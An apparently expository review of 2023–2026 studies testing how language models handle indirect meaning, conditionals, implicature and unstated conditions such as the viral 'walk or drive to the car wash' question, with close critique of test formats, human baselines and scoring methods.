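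The 21-point gap between people and o3 overstates how far models trail on ordinary remarks, because Arai and Ren chose hard items on which annotators and models agreed less often, or on which annotators had rejected the comment GPT-4o wrote for the scene. People agreed with GPT-4o's comment 81% of the time under ordinary sampling, but only 27% of the time in a hard subset. GPT-4o's rejected comment remains among the five options, so any model that reads the scene as GPT-4o did will get the item wrong. The apology in the music scene looks like an example, since apologizing is one of the 23 purposes and the sheepish expression would be an odd detail to include for any other reason.

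The way items were selected also favours people. At least four in five annotators had to agree on an item before it entered the test, so if the human average comes from the same annotators who set the answer key, it could not have been lower than 80%. GPT-4o scored 82% on all 819 items.

When models and people disagree about a scene in the hard items, the models often agree with one another, and their shared reading tends to be more dramatic than the human one.

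Instructions can partly reduce this tendency. Arai and Ren tried telling the models not to infer anything from a detail unless it was clearly relevant, and not to assume malice without evidence. Another prompt had the model work through the plain question, then the context, then the choice. On the full set, these prompts raised GPT-5 nano's score from 41% to as much as 73% and GPT-5 mini's from 71% to as much as 81%. The step-by-step prompt helped most. The prompts did little or nothing for the larger models, which may already follow such a procedure or may have a problem that it doesn't address.

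In another experiment, 16 people wrote scenes for the same questions and purposes as GPT-4o, and other people rated the results. The raters found GPT-4o's scenes more novel in 37% of comparisons and the human ones in 22%, with no clear preference in the rest. But they were more likely to infer the intended comment from a scene a person had written. Asked for a scene in which "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" is an insult, one person described a husband speaking to his wife after a failed home-cooked meal, while GPT-4o described an adult child mocking a parent's messy dining area.

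### When people themselves disagree

DRInQ keeps only items on which nearly everyone agrees. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) studied sentences that leave more room for disagreement. They gave 25 models and 313 people short scenes with an "if" sentence, in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish.

In one scene, Mary has said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money. In formal logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so Mary's sentence leaves open what happens if Paul doesn't mow. He might have earned €50 by cooking dinner. In conversation, however, most people take Mary to mean "only if", because she could have mentioned other ways to get the money if there had been any.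 This inference again relies on the maxim of Quantity and resembles the one from "some" to "not all".

In a second scene, John is not hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." Reading this as "only if" would be absurd, because John's hunger doesn't affect whether there is pizza in the oven. Linguists call this a biscuit conditional. The listener can conclude that there is pizza either way, and that Mary mentions hunger because John would want to know about the pizza if he were hungry.

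| How a listener takes "if" | Did Paul get €50? | Is there pizza in the oven? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal logic in both cases | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| "Only if" in both cases | No | No |
| The pragmatic reading of each sentence | No | Yes |

Morosi and colleagues scored answers against the last row. People gave the pragmatic answer about 88% of the time for sentences like the lawn one and 57% of the time for sentences like the pizza one. Most models applied the same rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed formal logic, and eight read "if" as "only if". One of those eight, Llama 3.3, had the best overall score of any model, with 97% on the first kind of sentence and 17% on the second.

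The question's wording may explain the logical group's result. "Based on what Mary says" sounds like a logic exercise, and someone who reads it that way has good reason to answer "cannot tell", which could not match either target. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro might do better if Paul's mother simply asked whether he had been paid. The wording doesn't explain the errors of the eight "only if" models. They did make a pragmatic inference, but they also made it in the pizza scene, where it leads to nonsense, so their answers to the lawn question look like understanding only when viewed on their own.

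Morosi and colleagues found that none of the model characteristics they measured explained why some models did better than others. Open models did about as well as closed ones, and reasoning models did about as well as the rest. The language also made little difference.

Human answers for biscuit conditionals matched the "right" one 57% of the time, so a model that reproduced human behaviour exactly would also score 57% and appear mediocre. *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that many studies assume one correct interpretation and so ignore how much people vary.

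One alternative is to collect ratings instead of right answers. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people and four models conditional sentences that seemed to take some fact for granted, and asked how likely that fact was. A standard kind of example is "If Sam is a diver, he will bring his wetsuit." A listener may conclude only that Sam has a wetsuit if he is a diver, since divers tend to own them. If the sentence begins "If Sam is a cyclist", there is no such link, and the listener is more likely to conclude that Sam has a wetsuit whether or not he cycles. The study varied this link between the two halves of the sentence. People's ratings reflected both how probable the fact was and pragmatic cues, while the models were inconsistent.

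### Too literal or too eager

These studies seem to disagree about which way models err. Arai and Ren note that earlier test sets consistently showed a bias towards literal readings, and Morosi and colleagues explain their results by a similar tendency to rely on the form of the words without fully using the context. But in DRInQ, models typically err by inferring too much.

*Comparing Human and Large Language Model* (2026) used a more open format, in which models listed the implicit information in a text as short structured statements and people reviewed the lists. People agreed with most of the statements but kept adding others that the models had left out. The models appeared more cautious than people about implicit inferences in socially rich contexts, but people were more cautious in shorter, factual ones.

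Part of the disagreement arises because the tests allow different errors. A model that has to write the inferences itself can leave some out. In DRInQ, a model that has correctly ruled out the literal reading still faces at least three wrong indirect readings, so the obvious way to fail is to over-interpret. The lawn and pizza questions allow both literal answers and misplaced inferences, and Morosi and colleagues found plenty of each. This suggests that current models have trouble judging how much inference a particular scene supports and may err in either direction, whereas older models were often simply too literal.

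This evidence covers models up to late 2025. Morosi and colleagues ran their tests in October and November of that year, and the newest models in DRInQ are from the same generation. Developers have since released stronger models, which could perform quite differently on these items.

### What a choice among answers leaves out

In a written test, the experimenter has already interpreted many of the speaker's cues. DRInQ's scenes describe a speaker as "timid", "panicked" or "sheepish", which someone in the room would have to judge from the speaker's voice or face, and might miss. The scenes are also short, so most of their details are there for a reason. A model that relies on the sheepish expression is using a rule that works well for short stories, where writers seldom mention an expression that doesn't matter. The rule is less suited to real conversations, where most of the details around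 a speaker are irrelevant to what they mean.

Models also lack the shared history between speaker and listener. If the older sibling had been condescending for years, the younger one could be correct to hear the offer to carry the shopping as hostile, as the models did. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that limited access to such background is part of why language models in general score low. They expect memory, sound and images to help, but know of no data on how much.

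The answer key also reflects a particular culture. About 87% of DRInQ's annotators lived in the United States, and Arai and Ren doubt that the test set would carry over to non-Western settings. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work by Gohari Sadr and colleagues on *taarof*, a Persian ritual of offers and refusals in which the right response is often the opposite of the direct one. In situations that called for *taarof*, leading models scored more than 40% below native speakers. By a standard measure, 84.5% of one model's responses were polite, but only 41.7% were culturally correct.

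The answers in these tests also have no real consequences. A participant who misjudges the house guest loses a point at most, while a real host who does so leaves the guest sitting in the cold. Real listeners may also prefer one interpretation, as when a teenager would rather not notice that a question about homework is an order. Listeners who are unsure can ask what the speaker meant, but Arai and Ren observe that people often avoid asking, because the speaker may have been indirect to be polite, and a blunt question would spoil that. A listener therefore has to weigh the risk of misunderstanding against the awkwardness of checking. Test participants don't face this choice, because asking the guest isn't one of their five options.

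The list of options also supplies the right interpretation. A model that picks "Please close the window" from five options might not have produced that interpretation without them. Arai and Ren regard their format as a minimum check partly for this reason. They think the real test of pragmatic understanding is whether a model can respond appropriately in a dialogue.

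## How test format and human baselines change the result

Two groups of researchers have compared people and language models on the same 40 questions and disagree about whether the people or the models did better. They differ over how people should take the test, how to read a model's answer and, for some questions, what the right answer is.

### The dispute over 40 questions

*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) uses questions that were meant to be easy. Each gives a few short statements about who did what to whom, with common verbs, proper names and no negation. For example, after "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4, Llama 2, and Google's Bard and Gemini, between December 2023 and February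 2024. Each model answered every question three times with no length limit and three times when told to use one word. Four hundred native English speakers also answered half of the questions each, three times per question.

As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Falcon and Llama 2 scored 66%, and Bard fell below chance. The models' answers also changed when questions were repeated. Bard gave the same answer all three times in only 66% of cases, and even Falcon, the most consistent, did so in 83%. Some errors were on simple questions. In one prompt, John read to himself, Anthony and Franck. Gemini answered that it was impossible to tell whether anyone had read to Franck, partly because the prompt did not specify what John was reading.

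Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack a real understanding of language. They added that 51 of the 400 human participants got everything right, which GPT-4 did not. But about seven in eight participants also made mistakes.

Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, replied that the questions are harder than they look. They gave the questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the statements and the question on one page, as in the original study. The other half read the statements first and could not look back at them when they saw the question. The model scores below are for one-word answers. The scores for GPT-4 and Falcon come from an earlier version of the reply, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*.

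| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |
| People, original study | 90% |
| People, statements and question together | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| People, no looking back | 73% |

Rakshit and colleagues prefer the 73% baseline. They argue that people usually hear or read a sentence once and reread mostly when they have failed to understand, so searching the page for an answer is closer to solving a puzzle. They concede that a model has the whole text available when it answers, but they defend their choice by pointing out that some models' word-by-word predictions correlate with how long people take to read each word. That correlation does not show that a model forgets the start of a passage as people do.

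People who can look back at the text are the closer comparison for what a reader can get out of writing, and they scored higher than GPT-4 and Falcon. The 73% is better evidence that these questions take people some effort. The reply therefore narrows the gap for the 2023 models but doesn't clearly reverse it.

The later reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, beat people in both conditions. Their perfect scores may overstate their ability, because Dentella and colleagues had put the questions and replies online and the models may have seen them in training. Rakshit and colleagues wrote new sentences for another part of their study to avoid this problem, but reused the original 40 questions here.

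The difference between the two human scores, 90% and 85% on nearly the same task, is also unexplained. Rakshit and colleagues attribute it to two very easy attention checks, which they say the original study counted towards accuracy. Dentella and colleagues say they left these out. Even if they had included them, adding two questions that everyone answers correctly to the other 20 would only raise a score of 89% to 90%.

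### What counts as a correct answer

Half of the questions have "no" as their target answer. One pairs the statement "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" with the question of whether Molly was kissed. The statement doesn't rule this out, so a strictly literal reader should say there is no way to tell. Although this is a test of basic comprehension, answering "no" requires a pragmatic inference from Grice's maxim of Quantity, that the writer would have mentioned such a kiss. The test also penalizes another pragmatic inference, that Donna kissed Molly back, although people often return a kiss.

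Rakshit and colleagues found that 40% of the questions involve kissing, hugging or greeting, which people typically do to each other. Participants in both new groups and in the original data made more errors on these questions. Bard and Gemini, the weakest models, also did worse on them. So some of the errors that Dentella and colleagues took as signs of a non-human process were on the kind of question that people also get wrong more often.

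Marking longer replies was another problem. When asked whether Molly hugged John, one model replied that the text did not include this information, and the original coders marked the reply wrong. They also marked Falcon's reply that Molly had laughed at Andrew as wrong, even though it was the target answer. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people judge all 840 of the models' free replies again, and changed a mark only if at least 80% of a reply's judges agreed. This changed 191 replies from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, a net gain in accuracy of 16 percentage points.

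That correction may be somewhat generous. People's own errors cluster on the kissing questions, so several judges could easily agree on the same mistake.

### Probabilities and outright questions

Rakshit and colleagues also tested Llama 2 by cloze prompting, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after each question. The target answer was more probable on all 40 questions, although the same model had scored 66% when Dentella and colleagues asked it the questions directly. The two probabilities were closer on the questions about kissing, hugging and greeting.

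A model that always produces its most probable word would give the same answer by both methods if the preceding text were identical. The gap therefore probably comes from differences in the set-up. Dentella and colleagues used a chat interface and allowed long replies in half the trials. According to Rakshit and colleagues, Dentella's team also did not start a new chat for each question, so a model could have treated a repeated question as a sign that its previous answer was wrong.

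In 2023, Hu and Levy tested language models on word prediction and grammar in two ways, by asking for a judgment and by measuring the probabilities the models assigned to text. The stated judgments often differed from the probabilities, and the probabilities usually gave better results. Hu and Levy think probabilities are closer to what a model has learned about language, whereas a direct question also tests whether the model can make judgments about language when asked.

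Dentella's group does not appear to have answered Rakshit and colleagues directly, but it had already objected to this kind of argument in a dispute about grammar. Its earlier study, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models outright whether sentences were grammatical, and critics re-evaluated the results. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) responded in *Reply to Hu et al* that judging people and models by different standards overestimates what models can do. The same objection applies to Llama 2's perfect score. The people in the comparison had to commit to an answer, and nobody measured whether those who answered wrongly had leaned towards the right answer. Llama 2's probabilities show that it had the information, but a user sees only what the model writes.

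In December 2025, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues reported in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* that a newer model, OpenAI's o3-mini, accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have". Linguists reject this sentence because it compares a number of people with a single person. But such sentences often fool ordinary speakers, and Goldberg and colleagues' participants leaned towards accepting a similar one about Russia. People's ratings conflicted with linguists' verdicts on six of the seven sentence types that Rakshit and colleagues tested. GPT-4o's ratings followed people's fairly well by default, and it agreed with the linguists on five of the seven when told to answer as an expert in formal syntax. Whether a model is wrong to accept such a sentence therefore depends on whether the researchers wanted it to match linguists or ordinary speakers.

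### The same inference measured in different ways

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) applied both methods to scalar implicature. People readily infer "not all" from "some", but are less likely to infer "The soup is not hot" from "The soup is warm". Researchers call this variation scalar diversity. A model with human-like pragmatics should draw the inference more often for some word pairs than for others.

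Cho took 60 pairs of a weaker and a stronger word, and used GPT-4o to write 100 sentences for each. The models were three sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen2, all small by current standards. After a sentence such as "The movie is good", Cho measured the models' preferences in three ways:

1. In the probability test, Cho compared how likely the model found "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as continuations.
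2. In the single-sentence test, the model had to say whether it could conclude one of these sentences from the first. Cho put the question once for each sentence and compared the probabilities of "Yes", so that a general tendency to say yes would cancel out.
3. In the choice test, the model saw both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and had to choose one.

Unlike Hu and Levy, Cho found that the outright questions usually produced more pragmatic answers than the probability test. The two methods' results correlated only weakly (−0.15 to 0.27). The choice test gave the highest scores, with several Qwen2 models close to 100%. But these models gave the same answer for nearly every word pair and so showed no scalar diversity, although their answers had varied a good deal from pair to pair in the single-sentence test.

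The test design may explain much of this disagreement. The pragmatic answer was always number 1 in the choice test, so a model that preferred "1" would get a perfect score. The probability test is biased the other way, because the pragmatic continuation has an extra word, "not", which tends to lower its probability. Cho concludes that neither method alone reliably measures pragmatic competence. The results support that conclusion, but they don't show how much of the disagreement would remain if Cho shuffled the options and corrected for length.

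### When the prompt states the rule

Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026) show in *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* how much the wording of a prompt can change a score. They tested an inference described by Levinson, in which an unusual way of saying something suggests that the thing itself was unusual. For example, "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he used the brake, while "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests something less direct, such as putting an obstacle in the road.

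They built 188 items from such sentences. Each pairs a sentence with a claim that the person acted either "in a normal, direct way" or "in an unusual or indirect way". The model has to label the claim as entailed by the sentence, contradicted by it or neutral, though "neutral" is never correct. In the answer key, "caused to stop" entails the claim of an unusual way and contradicts the claim of a normal one, and "stopped" does the reverse.

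Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, took the test with three different prompts:

| Prompt | Correct out of 188 |
|---|---|
| Asks only for the relation between sentence and claim | 0 |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning, including what a speaker would imply by that phrasing | 41 |
| States the principle, with the two sentences about Larry as examples | 188 |

With the plain prompt, the model answered "neutral" every time. This answer is defensible, as Butnaru and colleagues acknowledge, since people normally use these labels for what follows from a sentence, and Larry could have caused the car to stop by braking. Even the 41 correct answers are fewer than the roughly 63 expected from random guessing, because the model still mostly chose "neutral".

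Butnaru and colleagues think that the perfect score may show knowledge that the model has but does not use by default. This is hard to confirm because the prompt includes the explanation that complex forms imply "unusual, indirect" meanings, which is almost the wording of the claims. A model could get every item right by checking whether the sentence contains "caused" and whether the claim contains "unusual", without understanding why a speaker would choose the longer form. Four of the items also reuse the Larry sentences explained in the prompt.

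The researchers point out that the model's written reasoning varied from item to item, which suggests that it had not memorized the labels. But the reasoning would also vary if the model applied the rule mechanically, since it would still mention butter when the sentence was about butter. The researchers accept that the result could come from the instructions and suggest testing other constructions. Another check would be to state the principle backwards. If the model then reversed all its answers, the perfect score would mostly reflect its ability to follow instructions, rather than an ability to draw the inference without being told to.

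No people took this test. The answer key comes from theory, supported by earlier experiments in which Phillip Wolff asked people to describe events. They chose the longer form for about 85% of indirect events, but also for about 38% of direct ones. If both kinds of event were equally likely beforehand, a listener who heard "caused the car to stop" should think that the cause was indirect with probability

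0.85 / (0.85 + 0.38) ≈ 0.69

If four stops in five are direct, the probability drops to 36%. The human data therefore support a shift in belief, but not the definite conclusion in the answer key.

### Scoring against people who disagree

When people's answers vary, researchers usually treat the majority's answer as correct or keep only the items people agree on, as Arai and Ren did. In *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, Lombardi and Lenci call for comparing people and models in ways that preserve the variation. To study this, they built a test set by hand covering eight types of implicature. They suggest that the disagreements may also reveal gaps in linguistic theory.

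One option is to compare the share of people who give each answer with the share of a model's runs that do so. If p(a) is the share of people who give answer a and q(a) is the model's share, the distance between them is

d = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

This measure is 0 if people and the model give each answer in the same proportions, and 1 if they never give the same answer. In an invented example, 100 people judge two sentences. Ninety of them take "some" to mean "not all", and 55 take "warm" to mean "not hot". Model A draws both inferences on every run, while model B's answers vary between runs.

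| | "Not all" | "Not hot" | Accuracy against the majority | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 55% | | |
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.275 |
| Model B | 86% | 50% | 68% | 0.045 |

Model A gets a perfect score by the usual method, but its answers don't reflect that "warm" is a weaker cue than "some". Model B looks mediocre, but its answers are as close to people's as this experiment could detect, because a second group of 100 people would typically also differ from the first by about 0.045. Researchers who compare models with people this way have to decide in advance how to sample the model's answers, because a setting called temperature controls how much those answers vary.

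Matching people is not always desirable, because some of their disagreement comes from slips. In the experiment by Rakshit and colleagues, 27% of answers were wrong when people could not look back and 15% when they could. The extra errors are probably due to memory, and there is little reason to want a model to copy them. Some of the remaining errors, though, came from people who read the kissing questions differently, and we can learn something about interpretation from that variation.

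Researchers can also study people's mistakes for their own sake. The title of *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) is a garden-path sentence, which readers first misread and then have to reinterpret. They take "the human" to be the one the model misunderstood until they reach "chuckled". The study asked people and models the same comprehension questions about such sentences and found that stronger models were more like people. By contrast, o1-mini and GPT-5, which had perfect scores on the 40 questions, no longer make the errors that people do. Avoiding those errors is an advantage in a tool for checking a contract, but less useful in a tool for predicting how customers will misread one.

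### How old the tested models are

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5, which Rakshit and colleagues tested in December 2025, and GPT-5.1, which they used only for judgments of grammar. None of the experiments included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Cho's study appeared in May 2026 but used models from 2024 or earlier. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026), which tested models in 12 languages with questions like those of Dentella and colleagues, also included the older GPT-4o and Grok-3.

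The choice of method adds to the delay. To compare probabilities, researchers need access to them, which companies often restrict for their newest commercial systems. Much of the evidence from this method therefore comes from small or older open models, and researchers can usually test the newest systems only by asking them directly.

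## Questions with an unstated condition

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, which would have left him at the car wash without his car. The exchange spread widely because the mistake is easy to see.

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company whose software gives customers access to many of them. When asked once, 42 models chose "walk". When each was asked ten times, five chose "drive" every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models), 15 chose it sometimes, and 33 never did. Another firm, Rapidata, gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". People answering a two-option survey without a car to wash will misread some questions,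 so this figure probably understates how many would drive in real life.

Some of the right answers were given for reasons unrelated to the car. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In ten further tries, it gave the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

### What the question tests

The speaker doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash. The listener has to work out what the speaker wants to achieve and check both options against it. As with the gloves and the fingerprints, this takes a fact about the world and some idea of the speaker's purpose. Here, though, the unstated fact is a condition that any useful answer has to meet, not an implicature, because the speaker isn't trying to convey it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) connects this to the frame problem, which John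 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is that a system that reasons about actions has no general method for telling which unstated facts matter.

Some people objected that the question is unfair, and they have a point. By Grice's maxims, mentioning the 50 metres implies that the distance matters, and asking "walk or drive?" implies that either would do. A trusting listener might suppose that the car is already at the car wash. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company researcher Marina Danilevsky sees such puzzles as tests of whether a model can tell what a user intends, and thinks a deliberately unclear question reflects as much on the user as on the model.

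But the models mostly recommended walking because the distance was short and walking saves fuel. Their explanations don't suggest that they assumed the car was already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk there and then drive the car through it.

Danilevsky also said that the original question no longer works as a test because models have learned it from online discussion. Researchers therefore need variations on it.

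### The same curve with and without the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance. They asked seven open models about a car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and about a coffee shop at the same distances, where the traveller doesn't need a car. The models wrote nothing. Li and colleagues measured how probable each model found the two answers as its next word and calculated

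s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

so that a positive s favours walking. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, s would stay below zero for the car wash at every distance. In all seven models it instead fell with distance much as it did for the coffee shop, only from a lower starting point. Four of them show the range:

| Model | s for coffee at 10 m | s for the car wash at 10 m | Coffee: first distance favouring "drive" | Car wash: first distance favouring "drive" |
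|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | none up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

An s of +4.9 means that Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive". The need for the car makes every model more likely to answer "drive", but in six of the seven the effect is too small to outweigh the short distance. GPT-OSS-120B answers the car wash question correctly mainly because it has little preference for walking, even to get coffee 10 metres away.

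Li and colleagues describe the push as roughly constant and report correlations of at least 0.80 between the paired curves, including in two other scenarios, about a petrol station and a tyre shop. The correlations are weak evidence by themselves, because any two preferences that fade with distance will correlate. The push is also less constant than Li and colleagues describe. For Qwen3-8B, it is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances. The stronger finding is that no model's car wash curve was flat.

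GPT-OSS-120B's answers also depended heavily on the test method. It preferred "drive" in all six phrasings of the car wash question that Li and colleagues tried, but chose "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's ten tries. Li and colleagues set the distance at 100 metres, while Wunderlich set it at 50 and required the model to give its reasoning along with its choice.

### Which conditions models miss

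To see how far the problem extends, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday questions. Each of its main scenarios combines a cue that makes one option tempting, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated condition that rules that option out. Fourteen models answered the 142 scenarios in which the condition holds, ten times each.

| Kind of condition | Example | Average accuracy |
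|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural: a step or time window matters | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: something needed for the action is missing | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

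Presence conditions were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. Llama 4 Scout got 29.4% of them right, GPT-5.4 got 60.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1%. One possible reason is that the word "sofa" suggests something heavy, but no word in the car wash question suggests where the car is.

Accuracy was also lower when the cue was stronger. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, it was 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a car wash "literally 50 meters" away, and 84.3% with a weak one, such as a car wash two miles away.

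### Right answers from a cautious habit

These scores can't show that a model worked out the condition. A model could get every car wash question right by always recommending driving, just as a classifier can score well by relying on a shortcut. This habit shows only when the condition is absent. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the correct answer is to walk, but a model with the habit will still recommend driving.

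HOB includes versions without the condition, but they often differ from the originals in other ways, and by about ten words on average. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs that differ only in one small fact that should change the answer. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which changes the sensible choice because a lamp, unlike a couch, is light enough to carry.

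Before any model was tested, five human raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. A scenario could enter the set only if at least four of the five preferred the demanding action, such as driving, in one version and the easier action in the other. Two auditors also had to agree that nothing else differed between the versions. HOB's own scenario about washing a car before a road trip failed, even after a rewrite.

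Ten models then chose between the two actions seven times for each version. Li and colleagues define selectivity as

S = P(demanding action | condition holds) − P(demanding action | condition absent)

A model that always gets both versions right has a selectivity of 1. A model that always recommends the demanding action has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, even though it answers every question correctly when the condition holds. Claude Opus 4.6 has a selectivity of 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and GPT-5.4 has a selectivity of 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

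| | Demanding action when the condition holds | Demanding action when it is absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
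| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

All ten models applied a condition that was absent more often than they missed one that was present, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well they did. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition and would rank first by ordinary accuracy, but it ranks fourth by selectivity. GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time when the condition held, but only 80% of the time across both versions.

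Some of these errors may occur because the model prefers the safer option, not because it fails to see that the condition is absent. An adviser who is unsure of the errand has a reason to recommend driving, because someone who drives to buy a gift card still gets it, while someone who walks to have the car washed has wasted the trip. However, the raters chose the easier action about 90% of the time when it was enough.

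The human figure is optimistic because, as in Arai and Ren's test, it comes from the same ratings used to decide which items to keep. Even so, the data do not show that DeepSeek V4 Pro beats people, since the 95% confidence interval for its selectivity (0.82 to 0.92) includes the human figure. The intervals for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 do too, so the gap is clear only for the six lower-scoring models.

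The car wash problem persisted in July 2026, when Li and colleagues ran these tests. Across the ten models, the demanding action was chosen 73% of the time when a presence condition held and between 92% and 100% of the time for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the presence scenarios, but there were only 16 of these, and the viral question may have helped the models.

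Stating the condition outright mainly helped the models that often missed it. Compared with adding an irrelevant clause of similar length, it raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the information, not just the extra words.

### Numbers that invite a calculation

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, describe the influence of the 50 metres as salience bias, in which models focus on the conspicuous details of a request and overlook what the task requires. Their test set, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests for help with plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes quantities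 that make it look like an ordinary planning problem. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and doesn't supply a plan.

Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight passed less than 30% of the time. Pass rates fell as the number of irrelevant quantities rose.

These rates don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had failed and rewrote those that were too easy for it. SaliTrap also includes no matching requests with workable plans, so a model that objected to every request would get a perfect score.

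It does show that models can mention a problem and still proceed. GLM-5.1 recognized the impossibility but supplied the plan anyway in 44.0% of its responses. Wu and colleagues say that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing a trap, but their calculation leaves out responses that recognized the trap and declined. With those included, the figure is about 60%.

Wu and colleagues then returned to cases of this kind from four models and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. A model can evidently answer that a slotted spoon won't hold water and still help someone plan how many trips to make with it. This result is less surprising because all four models had already mentioned the problem in their original responses.

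### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

A better prompt might get a model to use a relevant fact it already has. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one question, about a car wash 100 metres away, and ran 20 trials for each prompt.

| Added to the question | "Drive" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role and facts about the user, including that her car is in the driveway | 6 of 20 |
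| The role and the STAR method | 17 of 20 |
| The role, STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

STAR is an interview technique in which the speaker describes the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Jo attributes its success to the "task" step. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful trials, and in terms of the person in the three failures. Once the model has written that the car has to get there, "drive" is the natural continuation.

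The difference between STAR and the facts alone is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller differences are weak evidence. Jo credits the further background with five percentage points, which is one trial in 20. With so few trials, the true success rate for STAR could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the improvement could disappear in a real product. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 100 trials with the short STAR prompt. When the same STAR instructions were inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching app, it succeeded in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may make the model answer before it reasons. In a separate test, one response began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the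 STAR steps and concluded that the user had to drive.

That explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing those instructions. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30–60 words, either of which could have contributed. The follow-up never tried Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so we can't tell how much of the perfect score was due to the technique.

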